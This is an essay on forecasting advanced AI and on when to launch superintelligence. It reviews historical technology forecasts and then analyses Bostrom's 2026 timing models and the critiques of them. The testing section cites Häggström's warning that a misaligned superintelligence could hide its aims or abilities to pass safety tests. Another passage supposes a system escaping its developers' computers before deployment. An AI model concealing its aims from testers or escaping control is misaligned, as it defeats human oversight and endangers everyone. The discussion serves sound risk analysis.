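- Szilard had written in February that he would cable if American physicists agreed on any steps, and for weeks no cable came. Fermi wrote two days after Szilard and didn't mention secrecy.
- The French team expected industrial power long before a bomb, and feared losing credit and funding if others published first.
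- A mistaken news report made the team think that the main result was already out in America.

The team's next paper, published on 22 April, estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. Within a week, scientists in Germany and Britain had alerted their governments, and German officials had decided to obtain all the uranium in the country. Weart concludes that Szilard's effort nearly succeeded and then failed disastrously.

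The possibility Fermi had put at 10% came true, though that alone doesn't make his forecast wrong. He built the first working reactor himself, and it sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942. Szilard told him afterwards that the date would go down as "a black day in the history of mankind", according to an interview published by the American Institute of Physics.

People who doubted that an atomic bomb would be built soon had better reasons than the outcome suggests. They were imagining a bomb made from tons of natural uranium, and Weart thinks they were entirely right that such a bomb was unlikely for many years. Only the rare form called uranium-235 would explode, and Bohr said in April 1939 that separating enough of it "would take the entire efforts of a country". Many physicists assumed that the next generation would build the bomb, if anyone did. But in spring 1940 Frisch and Rudolf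 Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough.

The American military had provided $6,000 for the research early that year, and the final cost was $2 billion. The bombs fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki less than seven years after the discovery of fission. Bohr had been roughly right about the condition, but he hadn't expected any country to meet it.

American physicists finally adopted secrecy in mid-1940. By then Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the result secret when the head of the Columbia group asked him to. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course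 of the war. The secrecy also misled Allied researchers in Britain, who went on regarding carbon as an unlikely choice.

Secrecy also made forecasting harder. Someone who followed fission through American journals after mid-1940 would have seen the field go quiet just as the work became serious. When well-known American names disappeared from the journals, Soviet physicists correctly concluded that the work was continuing in secret. Readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic also lack some of the relevant information, though their problem is milder.

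### The Wright brothers

The first aeroplane also surprised the people who built it. In 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright came home from testing a glider that produced far less lift than published tables predicted. Wilbur recalled in a 1908 speech that he had then told his brother people would not fly for fifty years. That autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift of different wing shapes. They flew two years later, on 17 December 1903. Wilbur said the experience had made him distrust his own predictions.

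That October, the *New York Times* had suggested that a machine that really flew might take one to ten million years to develop. Two days earlier, an aircraft built by Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had fallen into the Potomac River. The War Department had given Langley $50,000. His failure was good evidence against his own design but had hardly any bearing on the Wrights' glider experiments.

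The Army's doubts lasted longer than the newspaper's. By October 1905 the Wrights could fly 24 miles, and they offered to sell the government a machine. The Army turned them away without investigating the claim, and didn't order an aeroplane until 1908. The brothers had made it easier to doubt them by avoiding publicity and not flying for more than two years, because they feared that others would copy their design. People who judged by what they could see had good reason to be sceptical, but their information was years out of date.

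### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei. The hydrogen bomb had already done this in an explosion. In his opening address to a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would find a way to release fusion energy under control within two decades. More than seventy years later, no commercial power station runs on fusion. In December 2022, an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion experiment than its lasers delivered to the fuel, but the lasers had drawn about a hundred times as much electricity as the fusion released.

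A 1976 fusion plan by the US Energy Research and Development Administration complicates the common claim that this history proves experts promise too much, because the plan's dates depended on funding. Of its five levels of effort, the most expensive would produce a demonstration power plant by about 1990 and a moderate one by about 2005, while the cheapest might never produce one. In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant around the end of the century, but it didn't provide the money. In later decades, spending fell below even the lowest level in the plan.

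It would be unfair to count 1990 as a failed forecast, because it depended on money that never came. But the plan doesn't deserve credit either. Nobody knows whether the money would have bought a working plant, and physicists kept finding new ways for the hot fuel to escape. AI has so far received the money it needs. But the short forecasts for AI have other conditions, such as no deliberate slowdown, and if it arrives late, judging them would require checking whether those conditions were met.

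### Driverless cars

In October 2015 Google sent a blind man alone on a ride through Austin, Texas, in a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Forecasts over the next few years were ambitious. In December 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said complete autonomy was about two years away, and in 2019 he promised a million robotaxis for the following year. Ford said in 2016 that it would have driverless cars in a ride-hailing service by 2021. Lyft's president expected most of the company's rides to be in self-driving cars by then.

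Companies made large investments relying on such dates. Ford put $1 billion into Argo AI, a start-up that closed in 2022. Ford's chief executive said that year that profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off. Uber gave up its programme in 2020. But Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. In 2026 it carries paying passengers in several large American cities, while nearly all cars elsewhere still have human drivers.

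How well the forecasters did therefore depends on the question. After seeing the same demonstration in Austin, one person could have predicted in 2015 that a company would be selling driverless rides by 2020, which turned out to be right, just in time, while another could have predicted that such cars would provide most rides by 2021, which was badly wrong.

A self-driving car must handle rare, dangerous situations before it can do without a driver, and until then it saves little labour. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly in medicine for much the same reason. The comparison with cars works less well for AI research, because a coding agent that fails on some tasks can still save a programmer time, and a failed experiment doesn't usually injure anyone.

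### What happened to whole lists of forecasts

Famous cases are famous because someone was spectacularly right or wrong. Several researchers have instead scored whole collections of forecasts.

The best-known collection of technology forecasts comes from a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which lists a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had a panel judge them for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), the panel's eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that came true to "What were they thinking?" About 45% counted as accurate. The forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the spread of computers in business did best, while those of human hibernation and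 mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

Muehlhauser also worked out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in their main list of a hundred innovations. They gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted bets at odds between five to one against and five to one in favour, or chances of about 17% to 83%. This implies that they gave each innovation on the main list a better than 83% chance, but fewer than half came true.

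The table compares this result with those of three other studies. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, examined predictions by Americans. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested which of nine features of forecasts affected their accuracy. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, looked at forecasts for 2020.

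| Study | Forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Less than half fulfilled or on the way |
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | About 45% accurate |
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years ahead | 38–39% successful |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more ahead | 14% successful |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies by 2020 | Average score of 76% |

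The gap between 14% and 76% comes largely from how the studies scored forecasts. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event missed the predicted year by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. A forecast made in 2026 for 2036 would have to come true between 2033 and 2039, and one made for 2028 would have a margin of about seven months either way. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by 2020, even as an experimental system, and gave partial credit. Forecasters may be fairly good at predicting which technologies will arrive but much worse at predicting when.

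Fye and colleagues similarly found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This gives some support to extrapolating measured trends in AI, although many settings in the AI Futures Project's model are expert guesses. Forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, so there is no general correction to apply. The study excluded forecasts more than 20 years ahead, so the 14% figure doesn't cover an AGI forecast for 2050.

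In three of the studies, forecasts about computing were more accurate than those about other fields. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Military forecasts about information technology scored 87%, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 65%. Albright suggests looking for long-running trends in which capabilities rise and costs fall, as they did for computer chips. AI shows such trends, which gives some support to forecasts that AGI will arrive soon. But the successful computing forecasts were mostly about wider use of machines that already existed in some form, whereas AGI would do things no machine has done.

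These success rates don't count technologies that nobody predicted. The economist John Kay argues in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have greatly overestimated change in transport, medicines and materials, and underestimated it only in electronics. Kahn and Wiener could be right about most of the computing innovations they listed and still miss others. Kott and Perconti admit that their study also leaves out unpredicted technologies, and they consider failing to foresee a technology just as serious as predicting one that doesn't arrive.

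Wise found that predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself, and that expertise made little difference to either. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive may therefore be more reliable than forecasts of its effects, such as mass unemployment or the end of disease.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Fermi and Szilard could settle much of their scientific disagreement by experiment. After Szilard borrowed money to rent some radium, he and a colleague detected the neutrons in an afternoon. No single measurement could settle as much of the disagreement about AGI, because people disagree about how to define it and what the tests measure.

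Fusion research depended for decades on governments' willingness to keep funding it, because electricity companies have no use for a reactor that only partly works. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each intermediate version of their product. That revenue makes AI development less likely to run out of money in the same way, although investors can still lose patience.

The largest difference between AI and earlier technologies, such as aeroplanes, is that AI may be able to work on its own successors. If AI can speed up AI research as much as forecasts of early arrival assume, the slow spread of earlier technologies is a poor guide to what happens after full automation. But that assumption is what's in dispute, so it doesn't justify dismissing the earlier cases in advance.

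The story of Fermi's 10% appeals to people who want to stop the development of superintelligence, and it does show why a small chance of disaster can justify precautions. But it doesn't show whether the chance for AI is 10%, or whether a particular precaution would work. Szilard expected the bomb earlier than almost anyone else, and as a result he helped to bring it about rather than trying to slow it down everywhere. In the summer of 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that such a weapon was possible, and he spent the next months pressing the government to move faster because he feared that Germany would build one first. Badash and colleagues think that physicists were right at the time to fear Germany, but that they overestimated its scientific and technological abilities.

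## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk of haste for people now alive

If superintelligence could cure most diseases, delaying it for safety would let more people die of them. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the fullest formal attempt to weigh those deaths against the risk that superintelligence kills everyone. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose, and asks which launch date would be best for them.

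Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day and will almost certainly die within months. Surgery carries a much higher risk of death that day, but success would bring many more years in better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom thinks this comparison is better than the one other writers have made to Russian roulette, where someone who declines to play gives up nothing.

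### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. He estimates that the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If it is launched, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

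If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, life expectancy after launching is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years as long as x is below about 97%.

This figure is of little use for deciding what to do. The model leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower. It gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year, and treats a 1,400-year life as 35 times as good as a 40-year one. It gives no weight to people born later and includes no outcome worse than death. It shows only the risk at which life expectancy breaks even, and Bostrom told a commenter under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it would be highly misleading to say the model shows a 97% risk to be acceptable.

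The break-even risk also depends heavily on how much superintelligence would extend people's lives. If it extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 33%.

### When to launch

The next model allows for waiting. Let m0 be the hazard rate before launch (the chance per year that a person dies) and m1 the rate after a successful launch. Let p be the chance that launching now would kill everyone, and λ the rate at which safety work reduces p. With λ = 0.1, p falls by roughly 10% each year.

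A successful launch gives each person 1/m1 more years on average, so a launch with risk p is worth (1 − p)/m1 years. Waiting a little longer has three effects, stated here as rates per year:

- A share m0 of people die before the launch and lose what it would have given them, which costs m0(1 − p)/m1.
- The launch becomes safer, which gains λp/m1.
- People live through the waiting time itself, which gains 1.

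Waiting is worthwhile while the two gains exceed the cost. Multiplying everything by m1 and collecting the terms in p gives p > (m0 − m1)/(m0 + λ). The best time to launch is therefore when the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + λ).

In Appendix A, Bostrom gets the same result by writing expected years of life as a function of launch date and finding the maximum. His formula for the best launch date is t = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)], where p0 is the starting risk and r is his symbol for λ. If t is negative, the best time to launch is now. If safety work makes no progress, λ is zero and the threshold becomes 1 − m1/m0, the same 97% as in the simpler model.

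The table uses m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and a starting risk of 50%.

| λ | Launch when risk reaches | Wait | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% (already lower) | None | 700 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years | About 900 |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 4.8 years | About 1,190 |

The longest waits are justified when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. If it is very slow, waiting saves few lives, and people keep dying in the meantime. If it is very fast, the risk soon becomes so low that there is little benefit in waiting longer. From a starting risk of 50%, the longest justified wait is about 9.6 years, when the rate of safety progress (λ) is about 0.08.

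Even the best launch date can be very dangerous. With λ = 0.1, about 21% of the people alive at the start die during the wait, and the launch still has a 19% chance of killing the rest.

Bostrom's own tables give safety progress as an annual percentage fall in risk. A 10% fall corresponds to a λ of 0.105 and a 50% fall to a λ of 0.69, so his waits differ slightly from those above.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
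|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper gives 14.3 years for the top right-hand entry, a misprint that a commenter found by rerunning the model.)

Another commenter worried that if the model's answer is to wait three years, the answer will be the same next year, and so on forever. But the rule sets a level of risk rather than a fixed delay, so if safety work goes as expected, rerunning the model a year later will give a wait that is one year shorter.

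The constant death rate is a more serious problem, because it overstates the harm of waiting. At a rate of 1/40, 2.5% of people die each year. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Most people now alive will die decades from now, but a constant rate moves many of those deaths into the next few years. With a death rate of 0.75%, the best wait for λ = 0.1 is about 21 years instead of 9.5. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so a better estimate is between the two.

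### Patience, quality of life and fear of loss

Bostrom then adds other things that people might care about, including how soon benefits arrive. Many people care less about benefits the further off they are, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years count as only about 33, while the 40 years without superintelligence count as about 18. A successful launch is then worth less than twice as much as life without superintelligence, so the break-even risk in the now-or-never model falls from 97% to 44%. In the timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, discounting raises the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

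Superintelligence might also make life better. If life after launch were twice as good, with the same discount rate, the 11.3-year wait would shrink to 6.7 years. A higher discount rate can now shorten the wait instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want the better life sooner. At a rate of 5%, the wait falls to 5.7 years. Better quality of life can bring the launch forward only so far, because people killed by the launch would never experience it. Even an infinitely good life would justify waiting about 3.6 years in this example.

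Most people would refuse a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or end it at once. To represent this caution, Bostrom uses an estimate from health economics in which the value of a life grows as its length (after adjusting for quality and discounting) to the power of 0.74. Doubling the length raises the value by only about 67%. Using this estimate lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4, but the risk at launch is still about 21%, so the added caution does little to protect people from a gamble many would find appalling.

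The best launch date also differs from person to person. Under the basic rule with λ = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%, someone who expects to live 8 more years should want to launch at once, while someone who expects to live 60 more should want to wait about 13 years. Sick, poor and unhappy people also have less to lose from a failed launch. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories recommend, Bostrom thinks the launch should come earlier. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

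What Bostrom calls the "full cup" view of fairness supports waiting longer. It holds that dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond that adds little, so the young have the most to lose from an early launch and the old have little to gain. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people have mistaken the miseries of old age for a lack of value in long life. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that very old people value their lives, but not whether they would accept a 20% risk to their grandchildren's lives to extend their own. Bostrom suggests that concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, because younger people also want their parents and grandparents to live.

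### Moving fast, then pausing

So far, safety work has reduced the risk at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks this work would speed up once AGI existed, because researchers could study the real system rather than weaker ones, and could use it to help. Later they would run out of easy problems. In one of his eight scenarios, the risk falls as follows.

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
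| Before AGI | 5 years | 5% |
| First months with the finished system | 0.3 years | 70% |
| The following year | 1 year | 25% |
| The next stage | 5 years | 5% |
| Afterwards | No limit | 2% |

If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI becomes available and then deploy it. By then the risk has fallen to about 20%. If the risk starts at 5%, a pause of under four months is enough.

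Bostrom also considers what would happen if someone could speed up the first stage. With the same starting risk of 50%, it would be best to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. The risk at launch would be about 26% instead of 20%, but people would avoid a further five-year wait, during which about 12% of them would die at the model's death rate. If the starting risk were 80% or more, speeding up the first stage would no longer be worthwhile.

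He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down before they deploy it fully.

Bostrom's short pause follows largely from the stages he chose. His table for the eight scenarios has 44 cases in which some pause is best. In 32 of them, the pause ends exactly when one of the assumed stages ends, after 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years. If researchers made rapid progress for five years after getting the finished system, the best pause would often be about five years. Nobody knows how long rapid progress would last, because nobody has yet studied a superintelligence.

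The model also assumes that all the danger comes at deployment, so developers can safely build the system early and examine it for as long as necessary. A system able to escape from its developers' computers would already be dangerous during the pause before deployment, which would weaken the case for building it quickly.

The death rate might also change at this point. It could rise if systems close to AGI made it easier to create biological weapons or start wars, which would make waiting more harmful, or fall if anti-ageing treatments arrived without superintelligence, which would make waiting less harmful. In the scenario above, if the death rate fell to 1/1,400 as soon as AGI was available, the best pause would be 6.3 years instead of 1.3. Bostrom says that if people could count on a 90% cut in age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for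 50 years, since most people now alive could still expect to see it.

### Letting tests decide

A fixed launch date doesn't change in response to what researchers learn about the system in the meantime. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, the finished system has one of seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, and nobody knows which. Researchers run a test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing the test equals its current risk, so very dangerous systems usually fail, but a pass doesn't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

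The results change how likely each level is. If all seven levels start out equally likely, the average risk is 50%. One pass would then reduce it to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%. The best policy is therefore to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing.

In the scenario with five years before AGI, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

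The tests must also be ones that a dangerous system can't recognise. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, a critical essay on recent writing by Bostrom and Amodei, warns that a misaligned superintelligence would probably understand its situation well enough to hide its aims or abilities. Bostrom's test avoids this problem because more dangerous systems always fail it more often. If the most dangerous systems were instead the best at passing, a series of passes could be a reason for alarm.

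### Pauses that go wrong

No one controls the launch date, although Bostrom models it as the choice of a single decision-maker. He lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause came too early, people might think it was pointless and refuse to stop later, when stopping would help. A pause might exempt the armed forces and so move development into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while training stopped, leading to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when training resumed. A pause that governments promised would be short might become permanent.

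The expected harm from a pause depends on who pauses. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he put the current lead at only a few months. A government could impose a longer pause, with a greater risk of bureaucracy and military control. An international ban with effective inspection might keep countries from moving their work elsewhere, but it would be the most likely to become permanent, since AI development couldn't continue anywhere.

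One commenter objected that several items on the list describe pauses that fail, so they don't show that a successful pause would do harm. That is right, but people who campaign for a pause can't choose in advance whether it will succeed. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Consent

The surgery comparison is weakest on who decides. A heart patient chooses to risk only their own life, but a failed AI launch would also kill people who had refused the risk.

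Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks requiring every person on Earth to agree may be too strict, since it would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent. He doubts that Bostrom's calculations reflect what people want. He expects that ordinary people would find it outrageous to accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000.

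The researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the forum discussion, saying that the model leaves the timing of the surgery to a planner who ignores the patient's preferences. Bostrom replied that an analysis of the trade-offs can help a patient who makes the final decision, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without saying who ought to make it. He also expects that the actual decision process won't be fully legitimate. His reply answers Kulveit better than it answers Häggström, because knowing that an early launch would raise average life expectancy gives nobody the right to impose it on people who would rather keep their 40 years.

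Another commenter illustrated the same problem by pointing out that, in the now-or-never model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years of life. Almost everyone would consider that certain killing monstrous. Bostrom answered that the simple model leaves out fairness between people, and that there may be moral reasons to distinguish a lottery that kills people from allowing technology to progress. The second reply is less persuasive if developers go ahead with a launch knowing that it has a high chance of killing everyone.

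### The wish that humanity should continue

Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for later work. That view also counts people whose existence depends on our choices, although his own 2003 paper argued that it can justify even very long delays. His critics can object without relying on that view, because many people now alive want their families, their culture or humanity as a whole to outlast them, and the models give that wish no weight.

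In his reply to Kulveit, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can usefully examine each part separately. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, still objected to how central this view is to the paper. He argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have staked humanity's survival on remote chances of immortality. In their exchange, Bostrom said that governments come closer to benefiting their current citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people, but said this was far from being indifferent to human extinction.

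A small concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. The commenter who found the misprint reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, purely selfish people would wait 8 months, which gives them 1,120 years of expected life. If they gave up a tenth of those years, they could wait 11 years. That would cut the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to about 6% and still leave them about 1,000 years of expected life. The best date for selfish people is thus only slightly better for them than much safer dates, so it is a weak argument for haste.

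Häggström and Kulveit also expect people to quote the paper to support moving faster, despite its qualifications. Häggström thinks the paper's restriction to existing people lets Bostrom deny responsibility for conclusions he has chosen to publish. Bostrom conceded that such misuse was plausible and said he was not particularly good at staying on message. The abstract, with its surgery comparison and its slogan about the harbour, soon circulated outside the field, for example in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on the popular economics blog Marginal Revolution.

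### How soon people would live longer

In the models, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old from the day of a successful launch. Yet Bostrom expects AI systems just short of AGI to reduce deaths slowly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then time to reach most of the world. A superintelligence might shorten these delays, but the models include none.

Such a delay would have little effect on when to launch. If the treatments always arrived ten years after launch, launching a year later would still postpone them by a year, so the threshold for λ = 0.1 would stay at about 19%. The delay matters more with discounting. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the delay lowers the break-even risk in the now-or-never model from 44% to 31%.

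How long people would ultimately live matters much more. If superintelligence raised the average remaining life only to 60 years, the launch threshold for λ = 0.1 would be about 7%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 50% would be about 20 years. Averages can also hide who benefits. One commenter noted that if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would hardly change. Others pointed to outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI, which would lower the acceptable risk further.

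Several commenters asked why Bostrom didn't estimate the probability that medicine would greatly extend life without superintelligence, since he admits that this could justify a much longer wait. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make waiting less harmful, but said it had been slow so far. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible. He was less hopeful about cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, because hardly anyone signs up for it. He gave no numbers in his answers, so a reader who expects effective anti-ageing drugs by 2045 can't tell from the main tables how long to wait.

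### The missing measurement

The results depend most on the starting risk and on λ, which sets how fast the risk falls each year, and nobody has measured either. Bostrom's tables cover yearly falls from zero to 99%, and some of the waits last centuries once he includes discounting. One commenter said this range made it hard to know what to conclude. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says the models are meant to illustrate general patterns. He chose the 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, but once the models include discounting and caution, even a billion years wouldn't make an immediate launch best in every ordinary case.

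The same defence is weaker for λ. With a starting risk of 50%, the advice is to launch at once if λ is below about 0.024 and to wait more than nine years if it is 0.06. Two safety researchers could easily disagree by that much, and no experiment available today could show which was right.

The models also treat λ as fixed, though money, talent and access to the best systems presumably affect it. In the worked example with λ = 0.1, launching at the best date instead of at once adds about 200 years of expected life. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 adds about 290 more years and halves the wait. Someone who accepted all of Bostrom's assumptions would therefore have at least as much reason to pay for faster safety research as to argue about the launch date.

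## How future generations, economic growth and learning change the calculation

Bostrom's 2026 models count only people who exist or will exist anyway, and with many settings the best choice is to launch advanced AI within a few years. Other models also count future generations, extra income or what people learn while they wait. In some of these, a delay of millions of years would be justified to lower the risk slightly, while in others it is better to speed technology up.

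### Lives that delay would prevent

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) takes the impersonal view, which the 2026 models leave out. A very advanced civilisation could settle other star systems. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars, and assumes that 10 billion people could live around each. Every second of delay in settling them would then prevent more than ten trillion lives. If computers could run human minds, the figure would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

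Bostrom puts reducing extinction risk ahead of speed, even though these numbers seem to call for the fastest possible progress. Extinction would lose the entire future, while delay would lose only a small part of it. If civilisation could last a billion years, waiting 10 million years would lose 1% of that time, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point risk of extinction. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom considers a one-point cut in existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

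On this view, a pause of ten or fifty years does almost no harm in itself, and its merit depends on whether it makes a catastrophe less likely. A badly designed pause that raised the risk by 0.01 percentage points would do as much harm as a 100,000-year delay. The same paper already noted that speed matters more on a person-affecting view.

The argument depends on the future being very long and very safe. If a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction continued forever, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 more years, and a one-percentage-point cut in risk would justify only about ten years of delay. Discounting the future also reduces the delay that can be justified. Bostrom says the conclusion can hold with some discounting, but at a rate of 1% a year, the same cut in risk would justify about one year of delay.

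Acting on the argument may also place too great a burden on people now alive. Shulman and Thornley point out in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that society would have to reduce existential risk even if the present generation had to make extreme sacrifices, so democratic governments can't base their policy on the argument. They think governments don't need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

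### A yearly risk against a single one

Damon Binder's 2021 model compares the danger of waiting with the danger of launching to give a launch date, which *Astronomical Waste* does not provide. Bostrom's 2026 paper describes Binder's work as a minimalist model of timing. The only goal in Binder's model is that humanity survives.

Before launch, humanity faces a yearly extinction risk h from causes such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. Launching superintelligence carries a one-off extinction risk x, but success removes the other risks. Safety work lowers x over time. Waiting a year therefore costs h(1 − x), the chance that humanity dies out when a launch would have saved it, and gains that year's fall in x. If x falls at the rate λ, the gain is λx, and the two are equal when

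x = h/(h + λ).

This is nearly the same as Bostrom's formula for people now alive, with humanity's extinction risk in place of each person's risk of dying. With λ = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%, the best time to launch in Bostrom's basic model is after 9.5 years, at a risk of 19%. If h is 0.1% a year, the best time in Binder's model is after 39 years, when the risk has fallen to about 1%. Humanity's overall chance of survival would then be about 95%, compared with 80% if it launched after 9.5 years. But at the death rate in Bostrom's basic model, more than 60% of the people alive at the start would die during the longer wait, and their deaths don't count in Binder's model.

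The answer depends on h, which nobody can measure well. If h is 1% a year, the launch threshold rises to 9% and the wait falls to 17 years. A government that feared for its own survival might use 1% even if humanity's risk were only 0.1% a year, and so launch at about nine times the risk that is best for humanity. Publishing a safety technique that cut the launch risk from 12% to 8% could then backfire, because a government that would otherwise have waited might launch at once.

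The model also assumes that only superintelligence can end the background risk, h. Under that assumption, if safety work made no progress, launching would be the better choice at any risk short of certain death, because humanity would otherwise die out sooner or later. Someone who thinks treaties or better vaccines could bring h close to zero has no reason to accept that gamble.

### How long to run a risky AI

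Economists have added income to the calculation. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long society should run an AI that makes people much richer but might kill everyone. In the main example, the AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity, a figure Jones describes as completely made up.

After T years, consumption per person has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity still exists is e^(−δT). Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as

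δ × v < g,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. The expected loss of life is then worth 6% of a year's consumption, less than the 10% gain, so society should start. As people get richer, they value their lives more highly compared with further consumption. Society should stop when v reaches g/δ, which is 10.

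How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so welfare can never exceed a certain ceiling.

| γ | Growth in consumption | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
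|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% |

Economists often use values of γ between 1 and 2, the range where the answer changes most. At 1.5, society would run the AI for about 8 years and accept a risk of about 8%. The made-up risk, δ, matters just as much. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, the stopping point falls to 5, below today's value of 6, so society should never start the AI for any γ in the table.

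In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a one-off risk at the start and lets AI lengthen lives. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. Unlimited consumption from the first day would raise that only to 7.1%, because welfare has a ceiling. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year raises the acceptable risk under 10% growth much further, to 29%. Longer lives don't lose value as extra consumption does, so they can offset a much larger risk of death.

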